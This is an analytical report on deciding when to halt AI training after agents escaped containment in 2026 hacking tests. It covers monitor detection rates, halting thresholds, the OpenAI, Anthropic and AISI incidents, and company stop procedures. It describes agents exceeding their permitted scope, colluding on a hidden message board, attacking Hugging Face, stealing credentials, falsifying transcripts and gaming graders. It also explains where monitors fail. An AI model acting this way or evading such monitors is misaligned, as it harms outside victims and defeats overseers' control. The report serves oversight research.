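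OpenAI had no monitor running on the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the current system, in which small classifiers examine the model's internal activity as it produces text and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing. The system requires roughly 20% extra computing. OpenAI claims that it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the system after it knew what it had missed, and one past incident can't show how often the system would raise false alarms.

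The publicly reported detection rate is much lower. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) attributes to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report a finding that monitoring caught 50% of malicious behaviour. It adds that the monitor missed half of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught eight of the 40 every time. The monitoring appendix in Anthropic's report doesn't contain this result. Its detection rates are the 91%, 98% and 100% above, plus five out of five hand-edited transcripts. Axios doesn't name another document for the 40 attacks, so the 50% figure has no confirmed primary source.

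The monitor may also have performed worse than "caught 50%" suggests. If it missed 20 attacks every time and caught eight every time, it caught the other 12 between one and nine times out of ten, so its average detection rate was between 23% and 47%. The 50% would be the share of attacks it caught at least once.

### When a halt is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a real breach is under way. If the official halts training and there was no breach, she has wasted F, the cost of a needless halt. If the breach is real, she gains B, the loss that a timely halt averts minus the cost of the halt. Carrying on counts as zero. On average, then, a halt is worth pB − (1 − p)F, which is positive when

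p > F / (F + B)

Suppose a needless halt costs $200 million in idle hardware and delay, and a timely one prevents $20 billion in losses, net of its own cost. Halting is then the better choice if the probability that something is wrong exceeds 0.2 / 20.2, or about 1%. A decision-maker who thinks it 98% likely that nothing is wrong should still halt.

The cost of idle hardware is fairly easy to estimate, so most of the argument will be over B. With F fixed at $200 million, the threshold moves like this:

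| B, the net loss averted | Halt if p exceeds |
|---|---|
| $20 million | 91% |
| $200 million | 50% |
| $2 billion | 9% |
| $20 billion | 1% |
| $200 billion | 0.1% |

B combines how bad the breach would get if nobody acted and how much of that a halt would prevent, so people who agree about the danger can still disagree about B. In the earlier case of the stolen weights, a halt prevents nothing if the thief has no way back in. B is then negative, and a halt isn't justified at any probability, however serious the theft.

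Anyone who counts a real chance of human extinction among the possible harms of a breach gets a threshold for halting close to zero. If breaches occur on one day in 1,000, the risk on any given day already meets a threshold of 0.1%, so training would stop before any alert. That position is coherent, but it is an argument against starting the run at all, and an emergency procedure is a poor way to settle that question.

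The formula also leaves out the option of carrying on while somebody checks. Carrying on is sensible when the check takes ten minutes and the agent can't do much in that time. When the check takes a day, a provisional halt allows the same time for checking at much less risk, and smaller stakes are enough to justify it. A one-day pause that costs $5 million has a 1% threshold if it would avert about $500 million in losses.

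### What one alert is worth, and what two are worth

Suppose that a breach occurs on one day of training in 1,000, and that a monitor catches 80% of breaches and raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days. These numbers are illustrative, though the 1% is close to the share of traffic that Anthropic's monitors flag. Over 100,000 days, the monitor alerts on 80 of the 100 days with a breach and on 999 of the 99,900 days without one. So 80 of its 1,079 alerts are real, and the probability of a breach after one alert is about 7%.

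Most alerts are false, even from a monitor that detects 80% of real losses of containment, because ordinary days are so much more common. But the 7% chance that an alert is real is well above the 1% threshold, so a single alert would be enough for a halt, even though it wouldn't prove that containment had been lost.

Now add a second monitor with the same error rates, whose mistakes have nothing to do with those of the first. It confirms 64 of the 80 real alerts and about 10 of the 999 false ones. The probability after both alerts is 64 out of 74, or about 86.5%. Bayes' rule expresses the same calculation in terms of odds:

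odds after an alert = odds before it × (detection rate / false-alarm rate)

Each independent alert multiplies the odds by 80.

This result depends heavily on the monitors being independent. If both read the same transcript and tend to misread the same harmless things, the second might confirm 90% of the real alerts but also half of the false ones. That would leave 72 real alerts and about 500 false ones, so the probability that a confirmed alert is real would be only about 13%. If the second monitor simply copies the first, the probability stays at 7%. Similarly, five officials who have read the same log don't count as five alerts.

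A shared blind spot does more damage when both monitors are silent. If each monitor independently misses 20% of breaches, both will miss only 4%, and a day with no alarms leaves about a 1 in 24,000 chance of a breach. If they miss the same 20% and share their false alarms, the chance is about 1 in 5,000, the same as with one monitor, so the second monitor gives no reason for more confidence.

Anthropic has found a blind spot of this kind. It used past incidents to test new monitors that read the model's chain of thought. The monitors would have missed the incident in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as a simulation. Another monitor reading the same reasoning might not have helped, but a log of traffic to the real library would have. The figures in Axios, if correct, fit the same pattern.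 A monitor that caught each attack at random half the time would miss a given attack ten times in a row only about once in 1,000 tries. Missing 20 out of 40 means that those attacks had something in common that the monitor couldn't detect, so running it again didn't help.

The starting probability matters as much as the monitor. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. It later widened the search to some 481 million transcripts of many kinds. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, and a second pass through those found only the incidents already known, by then four incidents involving seven runs, or about one run in 69 million. Starting from one in 23,500, a single alert from the example monitor gives a probability of about 0.3%, which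 is below the 1% threshold, while two independent alerts give about 21%. An official therefore has to know what the model was doing when the alert was raised, because the same alert deserves more weight in a hacking test with the safeguards off than in an employee's spreadsheet task.

### When a model's reasoning becomes harder to read

Monitoring a model's reasoning is useful only while the model writes down what it is doing, and OpenAI's newest model does so less. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* (2026) quotes the GPT-6 Astra system card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in how far the chain of thought can be monitored. The blog post *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes the card's definition of monitorability as the extent to which the reasoning contains incriminating information when the model misbehaves. The Stack reports that OpenAI researcher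 Tomek Korbak said he was deeply worried by the trend and that this kind of monitoring "has no good substitute now".

OpenAI draws a milder conclusion in its safety overview for Astra. It accepts that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, but the evidence comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to do so. Astra is also less likely overall than its predecessor to break safety restrictions, and OpenAI has seen no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text.

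Both views can be right, because they concern different quantities. A better-behaved model lowers the starting probability of a breach, while a less readable one lowers the detection rate. Forkast reports that the share of misbehaviour caught from reasoning alone fell below 11% when researchers prompted Astra to evade oversight. This figure is second-hand and describes the worst case, but it illustrates the effect. If the detection rate in the example is 11% instead of 80%, one alert raises the probability of a breach from 0.1% to about 1.1%, barely over the threshold, and silence lowers it only to 0.09%. A day without alerts is then almost no evidence that containment held, and the official has to rely on logs and other records of what the model did.

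Anthropic never fully trusted reasoning text. In its April update, it claims only that if a subject doesn't appear legibly in the text, the model probably isn't doing long, step-by-step reasoning about it, which limits what the model can do covertly. Even this inference may become less reliable. A technical error exposed the chain of thought to the scoring code in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes, and Anthropic doesn't know whether this affected how the model reasons.

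A model's design may matter more in future. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's "looped" design, which passes information through parts of the network repeatedly. They worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might follow its example and take the technique further, until nobody could read their models' reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard. Without one, a rule that requires monitoring could remain in force while the monitoring produces steadily worse evidence.

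### A standard of proof for each act

The greater an action's downsides, the more evidence it should require. The standards below are only a proposal, and the percentages are meant to guide judgment, since nobody will know p to the nearest percentage point.

| Act | Standard | Rough probability | Evidence that would usually meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional halt of one run, for up to 72 hours | A credible alert that nobody has yet explained | 1% to 10% | One severe alert from a monitor or a log |
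| Public declaration | Clear evidence that the defined event occurred | 80% or more | Two kinds of evidence that fail in different ways, at least one of them beyond the AI system's reach |
| Halt on every developer | Clear evidence of the event, and good evidence that others share its cause | 80% or more for the event, and over 50% for the event and shared cause together | A forensic finding about the cause, checked by outsiders |

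The standard for a provisional halt follows from the threshold, which puts the burden of proof on showing that nothing is wrong. OpenAI's new rule does the same, because staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The barrier table's "potentially lost" category also does this, by counting a route as a problem when staff can't show from the logs that it went unused.

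A declaration needs more evidence than a halt because the provisional halt has already secured most of the benefit. Declaring today instead of after two more days of checking might avert another $1 billion in harm, perhaps by warning other firms. If a mistaken declaration would cost $4 billion in market losses and damaged trust, the threshold is 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%. In the worked example, two independent alerts would just clear that threshold, but two alerts from similar monitors would fall far short.

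A specific lead should be enough to justify privately warning a company that may be under attack, because such a warning has very little downside. Private warnings address the reasonable worry that victims would be left uninformed. OpenAI approached Hugging Face on 20 July because of the credentials its responders had found, and Hugging Face's reply supplied the missing half of the evidence.

Whether to halt every developer also depends on whether the other companies share the flaw. Suppose a halt would cost $20 billion if needless and have a net benefit, B, of $20 billion if they do. The threshold for halting is then 50%. An official who is 90% sure of the breach, but only 50% sure that others have the same problem, is 45% sure of both, which isn't enough. Only a review of the cause can raise the second number, and that takes weeks. Somebody who puts B at $200 billion would object that the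 threshold is 9% and that training should have stopped everywhere already. A standard of proof can't settle the disagreement about B, but it does make people state their estimates.

A less drastic first step is to ask the other developers to search their own records. Campus Technology reports that Anthropic found its first three incidents in a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI went public on 21 July and Anthropic on 30 July, so within nine days there was evidence that at least one other company had a related problem.

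### Would people stop taking halts seriously?

One objection to a 1% threshold is that it would cause frequent, nearly always needless halts, which people would learn to ignore. The example monitor raises more than 12 false alarms for every real alert. A company with 20 training runs under way all year would get 73 false alarms. If each one stopped a run for the full 72 hours, the company would lose about 3% of its training time.

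Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report provides evidence for the psychological part too. It describes how employees approve commands their coding agents propose. These reviews are weak, probably because the vast majority turn up nothing malicious and people stop being careful.

Lost credibility should be counted in F, the cost of a false halt. With B at $20 billion, an alert that implies a 7% chance of a breach justifies a halt until F reaches about $1.6 billion. The direct cost of a false halt is $200 million, so the damage to the system's credibility would have to reach $1.4 billion each time. A short pause that few people outside the company notice is unlikely to do that much damage, but a mistaken public declaration easily could. A mistaken worldwide stop would be even more likely to, because nobody would obey a second one. The objection therefore justifies high standards of evidence for declarations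 and worldwide stops, but gives little reason to set a high standard for the provisional halt.

Alert fatigue does affect how a company should run provisional halts. An automatic pause works even if nobody takes the alert seriously. But the person who lifts the pause will get used to finding nothing and may start lifting it without reading the alert. Anthropic's test of its own filter suggests a remedy. A company could plant a staged breach among the real alerts every few weeks, without telling the staff on duty, and count how often they lift the pause anyway.

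## How the stopping decisions of 2026 were made

In the summer of 2026, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had to decide whether to stop AI agents that had gone beyond their assigned tasks. In each case the agents were taking hacking tests without their usual safeguards, and the organisation running the test could end it. AISI ended its test within an hour of its first alert. OpenAI's staff investigated a genuine alert and let the test continue. They kept running such tests for another three weeks, apart from a short break for repairs, and in that time agents broke into Hugging Face.

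### OpenAI's earlier chances to stop

In May, agents in OpenAI's training runs began using an internal server as a message board, although the company meant them to work separately. By 26 May, some had also reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both at about that time, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). But the leaders who handled a serious alert in early July still didn't know about the message board.

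On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual activity on the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking test and found that agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that "stopping the evaluation run was not required". The report doesn't explain why or identify who had the final decision. One likely reason is that a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so behaviour that would be alarming elsewhere can look like the test working.

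Lack of evidence was only part of the problem. The responders didn't know that agents had gained administrator access to the server the day before, but they knew that the alert was real and which test had caused it. On the three-barrier table, this was arguably already a Grade 2 event. Stopping one test also costs little. If a pause would have cost $1 million and could have averted $50 million in harm (both figures are invented), it was worth ordering if the chance of that harm was above about 2%.

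The agents carried on until 4 July, when their traffic crashed the server. Responders investigated the crash the next day and found that agents had administrator-level control. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes they knew about and started a rebuilt version. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and within about a day agents had found another way to the internet.

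The agents first took internal data from Hugging Face on 11 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days after it ended. The alert that finally led to a stop came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and was about agents attacking OpenAI itself. Responders began ending the tests at 17:37. In the meantime, agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and read 956 stored credentials and other secrets.

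| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| First known unauthorised internet access, 26 May | OpenAI begins stopping the tests, 19 July | 54 days |
| Alert after which staff let the test continue, 27 June | First internal data taken from Hugging Face, 11 July | 14 days |
| Alert of 27 June | OpenAI begins stopping the tests, 19 July | 22 days |
| First internal data taken from Hugging Face, 11 July | Alert that led to the stop, 19 July | 8 days, 7 hours |
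| Alert of 19 July | OpenAI begins stopping the tests | 5 hours, 34 minutes |
| Hugging Face's announcement, 16 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, 20 July | 4 days |

Most of the 54 days passed after somebody at OpenAI had seen a warning sign. The company accepts that it should have responded faster to some early signals. After stopping the test, OpenAI didn't end all training and inference with the main model involved until 25 July. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

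Nearly all of this timeline comes from OpenAI. The main outside check comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices with access to over a thousand agent transcripts. OpenAI did not pay them but could redact non-public information. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and their agreement excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. Their assessment therefore provides a lot of evidence about the agents, but it can't be used to confirm why staff let the test run on 27 June.

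The OpenAI incident shows how quickly the harm from waiting grew. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. On the evening of 8 July, one of them posted the first message on a new board, and more than 50 joined within a few hours. Stopping the test that evening would have interrupted a few dozen agents trading tips on how to cheat. About 1,200 agents eventually took part, sending over 70,000 messages and files. Once agents had found a way into Hugging Face on 11 July, over 90% of those active on the board, roughly 700, quickly joined the attack.

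OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, but the outside investigators didn't test this claim. Even if the claim is right, a page on 9 or 10 July would have come almost two weeks after the alert of 27 June. OpenAI had an alert in time but lacked a rule requiring staff to act on it, and has since introduced one.

### How AISI and Anthropic stopped their tests

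On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving one of its test machines. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had declared a security incident, ended every run and isolated the machines. It also cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. AISI worked out the full extent of the incident only afterwards. There had been 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

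This was effectively a provisional halt, since AISI stopped first and investigated later, without waiting to decide whether the event met a definition. AISI stresses that no agent escaped its sandbox, because it had deliberately given the agents internet access. The event might not have counted at all under the three-barrier table, since the agents left by a route that AISI had approved. An official bound by that table would have needed the residual clause to act.

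The comparison makes AISI's response look somewhat better than it was. AISI had to deal with 122 runs rather than tens of thousands of agents. Its alert also came a week after OpenAI had disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, when any security team would have taken odd traffic seriously. The hour is measured from the alert, but the agents' activity had begun on 25 July. AISI admits that it noticed the activity through general security monitoring because it had no system monitoring the tests as they ran.

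Anthropic found its incidents through a review that it began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Reviewers soon found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests that day. It confirmed the three incidents on Friday 24 July, told the affected organisations on Monday 27 July and went public on 30 July. The earliest incidents dated from April, so for about three months nobody made any decision about them because nobody knew they had happened. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed them either.

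| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What led to the stop | A security alert, after staff had let the test run on through an earlier one | A review of old transcripts | A security alert |
| Time outside activity had gone undetected | 8 days | 12 to 16 weeks | Up to 3 days |
| Time from alert or review to stop | 5.5 hours to begin | Same day | Within an hour |
| What staff stopped first | One hacking test | All hacking tests | All related tests, and staff access to the most capable models |

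Anthropic acted on a possibility, which is the right standard for a stop that does little harm and can be reversed. It was slower to warn the victims, letting a weekend pass between finding the incidents and reporting them. That delay was risky because Claude had taken login credentials from one organisation and reached a database with several hundred rows of its live data. The credentials could have stayed valid the whole time, and only the organisation could cancel them.

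Australia's government also heard late, receiving a report in September about access to a Medicare portal in June. The dates alone don't show whether someone discovered the access late or disclosed it late. Better monitoring would help if the delay was in discovery, but late disclosure calls for a legal duty to notify by a deadline.

### Would the AI Kill Switch Act have covered the July attack?

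The AI Kill Switch Act is a fair test of whether a definition written in advance works in a real case. The draft is dated 13 July, the last day of the attack and before the attack became public, so the drafters can't have tailored the text to these facts. The U.S. House of Representatives lists the bill as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July.

The first difficulty is that the U.S. House of Representatives bill may not apply to the model that drove most of the attack, an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. To be covered, a company must make "such technology" available to third parties. If that phrase means the particular system, OpenAI wasn't a covered company with respect to the research model. The Secretary's power to step in could then have depended on the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell but which accounted for only roughly 5% of the activity,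 according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the outside investigation.

Two of the four kinds of covered incident don't fit the published facts. OpenAI's report describes no deaths and gives no figure for the damage. It also describes no agent sabotaging a shutdown. Nobody gave a stop instruction on 27 June, so no agent could have resisted one.

It is less clear whether the agents' behavior counts as concealment. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they examined, but OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two accounts may be compatible. Greenblatt explains that agents wrote some false entries, but that the investigators never saw them succeed in altering the main record afterwards. An official would have to resolve this before relying on the clause.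 She would also have to decide whether it matters whom the agents meant to deceive, because they were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer and seldom seemed interested in deceiving people. The bill refers to concealment from a "monitoring or shutdown mechanism", and a scorer that the agents expected to read their transcripts is arguably a monitor.

The clause on unintended goals probably fits best. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that deliberately risked failing their own tests to gather information for the others, and OpenAI found that some had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were collecting access and credentials for the group. If the agents had cheated only to pass their tests, they would still have been pursuing a goal OpenAI intended. Helping a group of agents that weren't meant to be in contact is hard to describe that way, even if "goal" means only the final aim.

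All this counts for nothing if the bill's exclusion for "red-teaming or other structured testing" applies.

OpenAI could argue that the whole attack fell within a structured test. It had set the agents a hacking task to measure how well they could hack, and they were still trying to pass when they broke into Hugging Face. The text somewhat supports this argument, because it requires a controlled environment only for red-teaming. On this interpretation, no covered incident occurred, however far the agents got.

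The government could reply that the exclusion protects only what stays inside the test. Hugging Face's servers were real, OpenAI didn't control them, and Hugging Face hadn't agreed to take part. The exclusion would then have stopped applying on 8 July, when agents reached the internet, or on 11 July at the latest. That interpretation fits the bill's purpose much better, but the wording is loose enough that OpenAI would have had a respectable case in court.

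Even on the government's interpretation, the bill's 15-day reporting deadline would have come too late. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July, so a report counted from that date would have been due on 4 August. If the on-call staff's findings on 27 June had already counted as awareness of a covered incident, the report would still not have been due until 12 July, the day after the break-in started.

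### Poor security or a warning of losing control?

The UN panel gave two explanations for the July attack: neglected security, and training that leads agents to adopt goals of their own. Both also apply to the other incidents.

There is plenty of evidence that security was poor. OpenAI ran the July tests without the safeguards it uses in its products. When it later repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software that surround its public models, agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. The test itself was also partly broken. Agents with a fair chance of passing mostly had no reason to cheat, but OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from those 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved.

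At Anthropic, a misunderstanding with an outside contractor left the test machines connected to the internet, while the prompt told Claude they weren't. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. AISI had mistakenly led agents in some runs to believe they couldn't solve the task without going outside its scope. With better preparation, many of these runs would presumably have been uneventful.

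OpenAI tried the ordinary remedy between 5 and 7 July, and it failed. Its staff found the compromised server, closed the holes they knew of and restarted, but agents found new holes in about a day. A hundredfold reduction is encouraging, though it comes from OpenAI's own experiments after the event. Even with that reduction, a company that launches tens of thousands of agents could still see a few break out, and in July one agent's discovery was enough to bring in hundreds of others.

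The agents' reasoning is also hard to explain by a bad setup. According to Wijk and colleagues, they realised that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope and unethical, but joined in because they thought it would help their peers. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then did so after another agent approved it and set a six-minute deadline. Other agents refused to take part, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data. But so many agents did take part that a safety plan can't rely on some of them refusing.

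The training evidence­ points the same way.

OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main research model and found that agents probed forbidden parts of their environment more and more as the run went on. Training had rewarded them when the probing worked. Some of the agents had also trained during the weeks when the first message board was in use, so closing the board in July didn't remove what they had learned from it. This is close to the UN panel's more serious explanation.

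The other cases are weaker evidence of the same kind. AISI notes that some agents went outside the task even when they had the instructions they needed to solve it properly. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and continued, while a newer internal model stopped once it realised its target was real. Anthropic took this as a hopeful sign about newer models, but cautioned that three separate incidents aren't a controlled comparison.

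OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" and accepts that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler was more cautious after the first two disclosures. It said they didn't establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical. That was reasonable based on two cases, but The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, and AISI's case came from a government body with no product to sell.

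Whether the July incident was already a loss of control depends on the definition. It wasn't under the stricter definition used by Bengio and colleagues, because OpenAI regained control within days. The UN panel's definition covers cases where people can't reliably "direct, constrain or stop" a system. OpenAI could stop its agents once it tried, and there is no published sign that they resisted, but it had failed to constrain them even after a deliberate attempt. Configuration mistakes created much of the agents' opportunity, and their training seems to explain how they used it.

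Staff could stop the test on 27 June without knowing whether the network was badly configured or the model had learned to break out, because a pause made sense in either case. The cause mattered more for the restart on 7 July, because patching the server was enough only if the server was the whole problem. METR wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, including what motives drove the agents and how training produced those motives. That kind of investigation would have taken far longer than the two days OpenAI spent on repairs.

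## Who inside an AI company may stop a run

In June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the hacking test didn't need to be stopped, and the company hasn't said publicly who could have overruled them. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary on the company's incident report, criticizes the report for including none of the employees' reasoning. Outsiders therefore can't tell why the staff saw no need to stop the test, or whether they had the authority to stop it.

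In most AI companies, the decision to stop could come from about five levels. The assessments below are rough, and companies differ.

| Who or what stops the run | Speed | Knowledge | Interest in the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic stop | Seconds to minutes | Only what its sensors measure | None, though managers choose its threshold |
| On-call responder | Minutes to an hour, day or night | The alert and the logs, but often not what other teams have seen | Fear of blame for a needless stop or a missed one |
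| Safety team | Hours to days | The model's test results and history | Its job is safety, but its members owe their posts to management |
| Chief executive | Hours, after a briefing | Summaries, plus the company's finances and rivals | The largest: revenue, investors and the race with other companies |
| Board committee | Days | Mostly what management provides | Less direct, but directors also answer for the company's survival |

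None of these decision-makers is fast, well informed and independent all at once. One sensible response is to require higher rank for larger stops. Axios describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company's account. An AI developer could similarly let any engineer on duty pause one test, but let only executives freeze all training.

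### Automatic stops

OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026), the company told two members of Congress in a letter on 2 September that its engineers were working on this, but people still make the decision. As an intermediate step, OpenAI is building software that ends an evaluation if the staff it pages don't respond within a short time. This would help when an engineer is asleep or a pager is broken, but anyone who answers would still decide whether to stop the evaluation.

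Anthropic has focused more on testing whether its monitors can spot sabotage than on automatic shutdown, according to Axios. Automatic shutdown depends on that work, because it won't trigger if the monitor misses sabotage and will stop a run needlessly if the monitor raises a false alarm.

An automatic shutdown still depends on human judgment, because somebody chooses the threshold beforehand and somebody can switch the mechanism off. If it trips ten times in a week during a run that the company badly wants to finish, the research team will ask for a higher threshold. Whoever agrees is deciding in advance to let training continue in some cases where it would have stopped, so the company should name that person and record every change to the threshold.

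### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's current procedure gives on-call responders the main role. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August 2026, describes most of the procedure, and the company's technical report adds some details.

1. Monitoring software surfaces some concerning activity. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of that moment.
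2. If the software identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it sends a highest-priority alert, which pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour.
3. The people it pages can end the experiment immediately if they choose.
4. If they can't conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The last step is a default rule for when the people in charge are still unsure. A run now stops unless somebody can show that it's safe to continue, whereas in June the test carried on unless somebody decided to stop it.

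This change probably matters more than the responder's rank. Suppose a company gets 200 highest-priority alerts and 14 are real, about the same 7% as in the earlier single-monitor example. Suppose also that responders find the right answer within 30 minutes for half of the alerts and remain unsure about the rest.

| Rule | Real breaches stopped | Needless pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on unless responders confirm a breach | 7 of 14 | 0 |
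| The same, but with senior experts who settle 60% of alerts in time | About 8 of 14 | 0 |
| Pause unless responders show that the alert is false | 14 of 14 | 93 |

Handing the decision to better-qualified people stops about one more breach, and reversing the default stops seven more. Reversing the default also causes 100 extra pauses, 93 of them needless. At $5 million per pause, the 100 pauses cost $500 million, which is worthwhile if each of the seven breaches would have caused more than about $71 million in harm.

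The default also helps junior responders. An engineer who halts an expensive run on her own judgment has to defend that decision to more senior colleagues. Under the default, she has followed the procedure, and a colleague who wants to continue has to supply the proof. If the safety team thinks an alert is real and the research team doesn't, they presumably haven't established anything conclusively, so the run should pause.

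The rule has some weaknesses. OpenAI "expects" a pause but has published no consequence for failing to pause. The duty applies only to the highest-priority alerts. The research team, which wants its results, helps judge whether the evidence is conclusive.

### What can happen in an hour

The two 30-minute periods add up to an hour, but the hour begins when the monitoring software flags the activity. If the software detects an escape six hours late, the pause could come seven hours after the escape. Stopping the work also takes time. In July, OpenAI took more than five hours to begin stopping it, and it is now building tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by task or type of agent.

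Agents can also act too quickly for responders who take the full hour, as they did twice during the incident. OpenAI's log shows that agents obtained an administrator token for the internal package server at 20:15 on 26 June and had created two administrator accounts of their own by 20:37. On 11 July, one of Hugging Face's machines first disclosed its internal configuration at 04:38, and live credentials were on the agents' message board 26 minutes later.

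A one-hour procedure would have left plenty of time to prevent the wider attack, because agents got back onto the internet just after midnight on 8 July, about 76 hours before they took anything from Hugging Face. Such a procedure is fast enough for an attack that builds over days if the monitor notices an early step. A company needs an automatic stop, or barriers that work without one, to prevent theft that takes minutes.

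The procedure doesn't cover all work. OpenAI requires the monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. The main model in July was comparable in scale to Sol, so the requirement would presumably have covered it. But The Next Web reports that OpenAI left that model unmonitored, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed to the company underestimating what the model could do. A rule with a capability threshold could fail in the same way if staff misjudge the next model.

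### Who decides on larger stops at OpenAI

Whoever is on duty can pause a single test, but the power to halt a model's development lies with more senior people. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the "Critical" level in any of them, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

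This is a real commitment to stop, but OpenAI decides when the halt begins and ends. In cybersecurity, a model can count as Critical if it can find and develop working exploits "of all severity levels" in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) cites an expert who found it unclear whether the exploits in the Hugging Face attack were severe enough. The halt lasts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. Other parts of the framework require those safeguards to reduce the risk sufficiently during development, which OpenAI also judges. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the framework doesn't specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment".

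On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra. Eleven days later, some Astra training and evaluations were running under new security controls, while a significant number remained paused. This partial halt may still have complied with the clause if the new controls met a Critical standard, but the framework contained no such standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical capability, but it was still planning the update on 18 August.

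Under the framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes "all final decisions" and can do so without the group, which can't "filibuster". The company's leadership also appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms. So, at least under this document, the people who know most about the risk can't stop anything by themselves.

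Only the board ranks above the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2023 version, welcomed the board's power to overrule the chief executive because it gave directors an option short of firing him. It also asked how the company would keep directors informed and whether the override would work in practice. Those doubts look reasonable after July, when even the leaders handling the incident didn't know about the agents' message board. Under a fast track for urgent risks, the group's chair coordinates an "immediate reaction" with the leadership, but the process has no deadline.

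Most of these provisions concern the release of a finished model, so they are less helpful when an agent escapes during training. OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach in May, when it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. The *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions an incident response plan and teams that can act to contain an incident, but it does not name anyone who may halt training. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for further detail on governance.

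After the attack, OpenAI's technical report listed "decision rights" as something the company still had to clarify, including who may pause or terminate activity, isolate systems and approve their return to service. Responders therefore had a clear instruction for the first hour, but the company had not finished deciding who would be in charge after that.

### Pause clauses at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

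An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the policies of three leading AI companies. All three set conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate.

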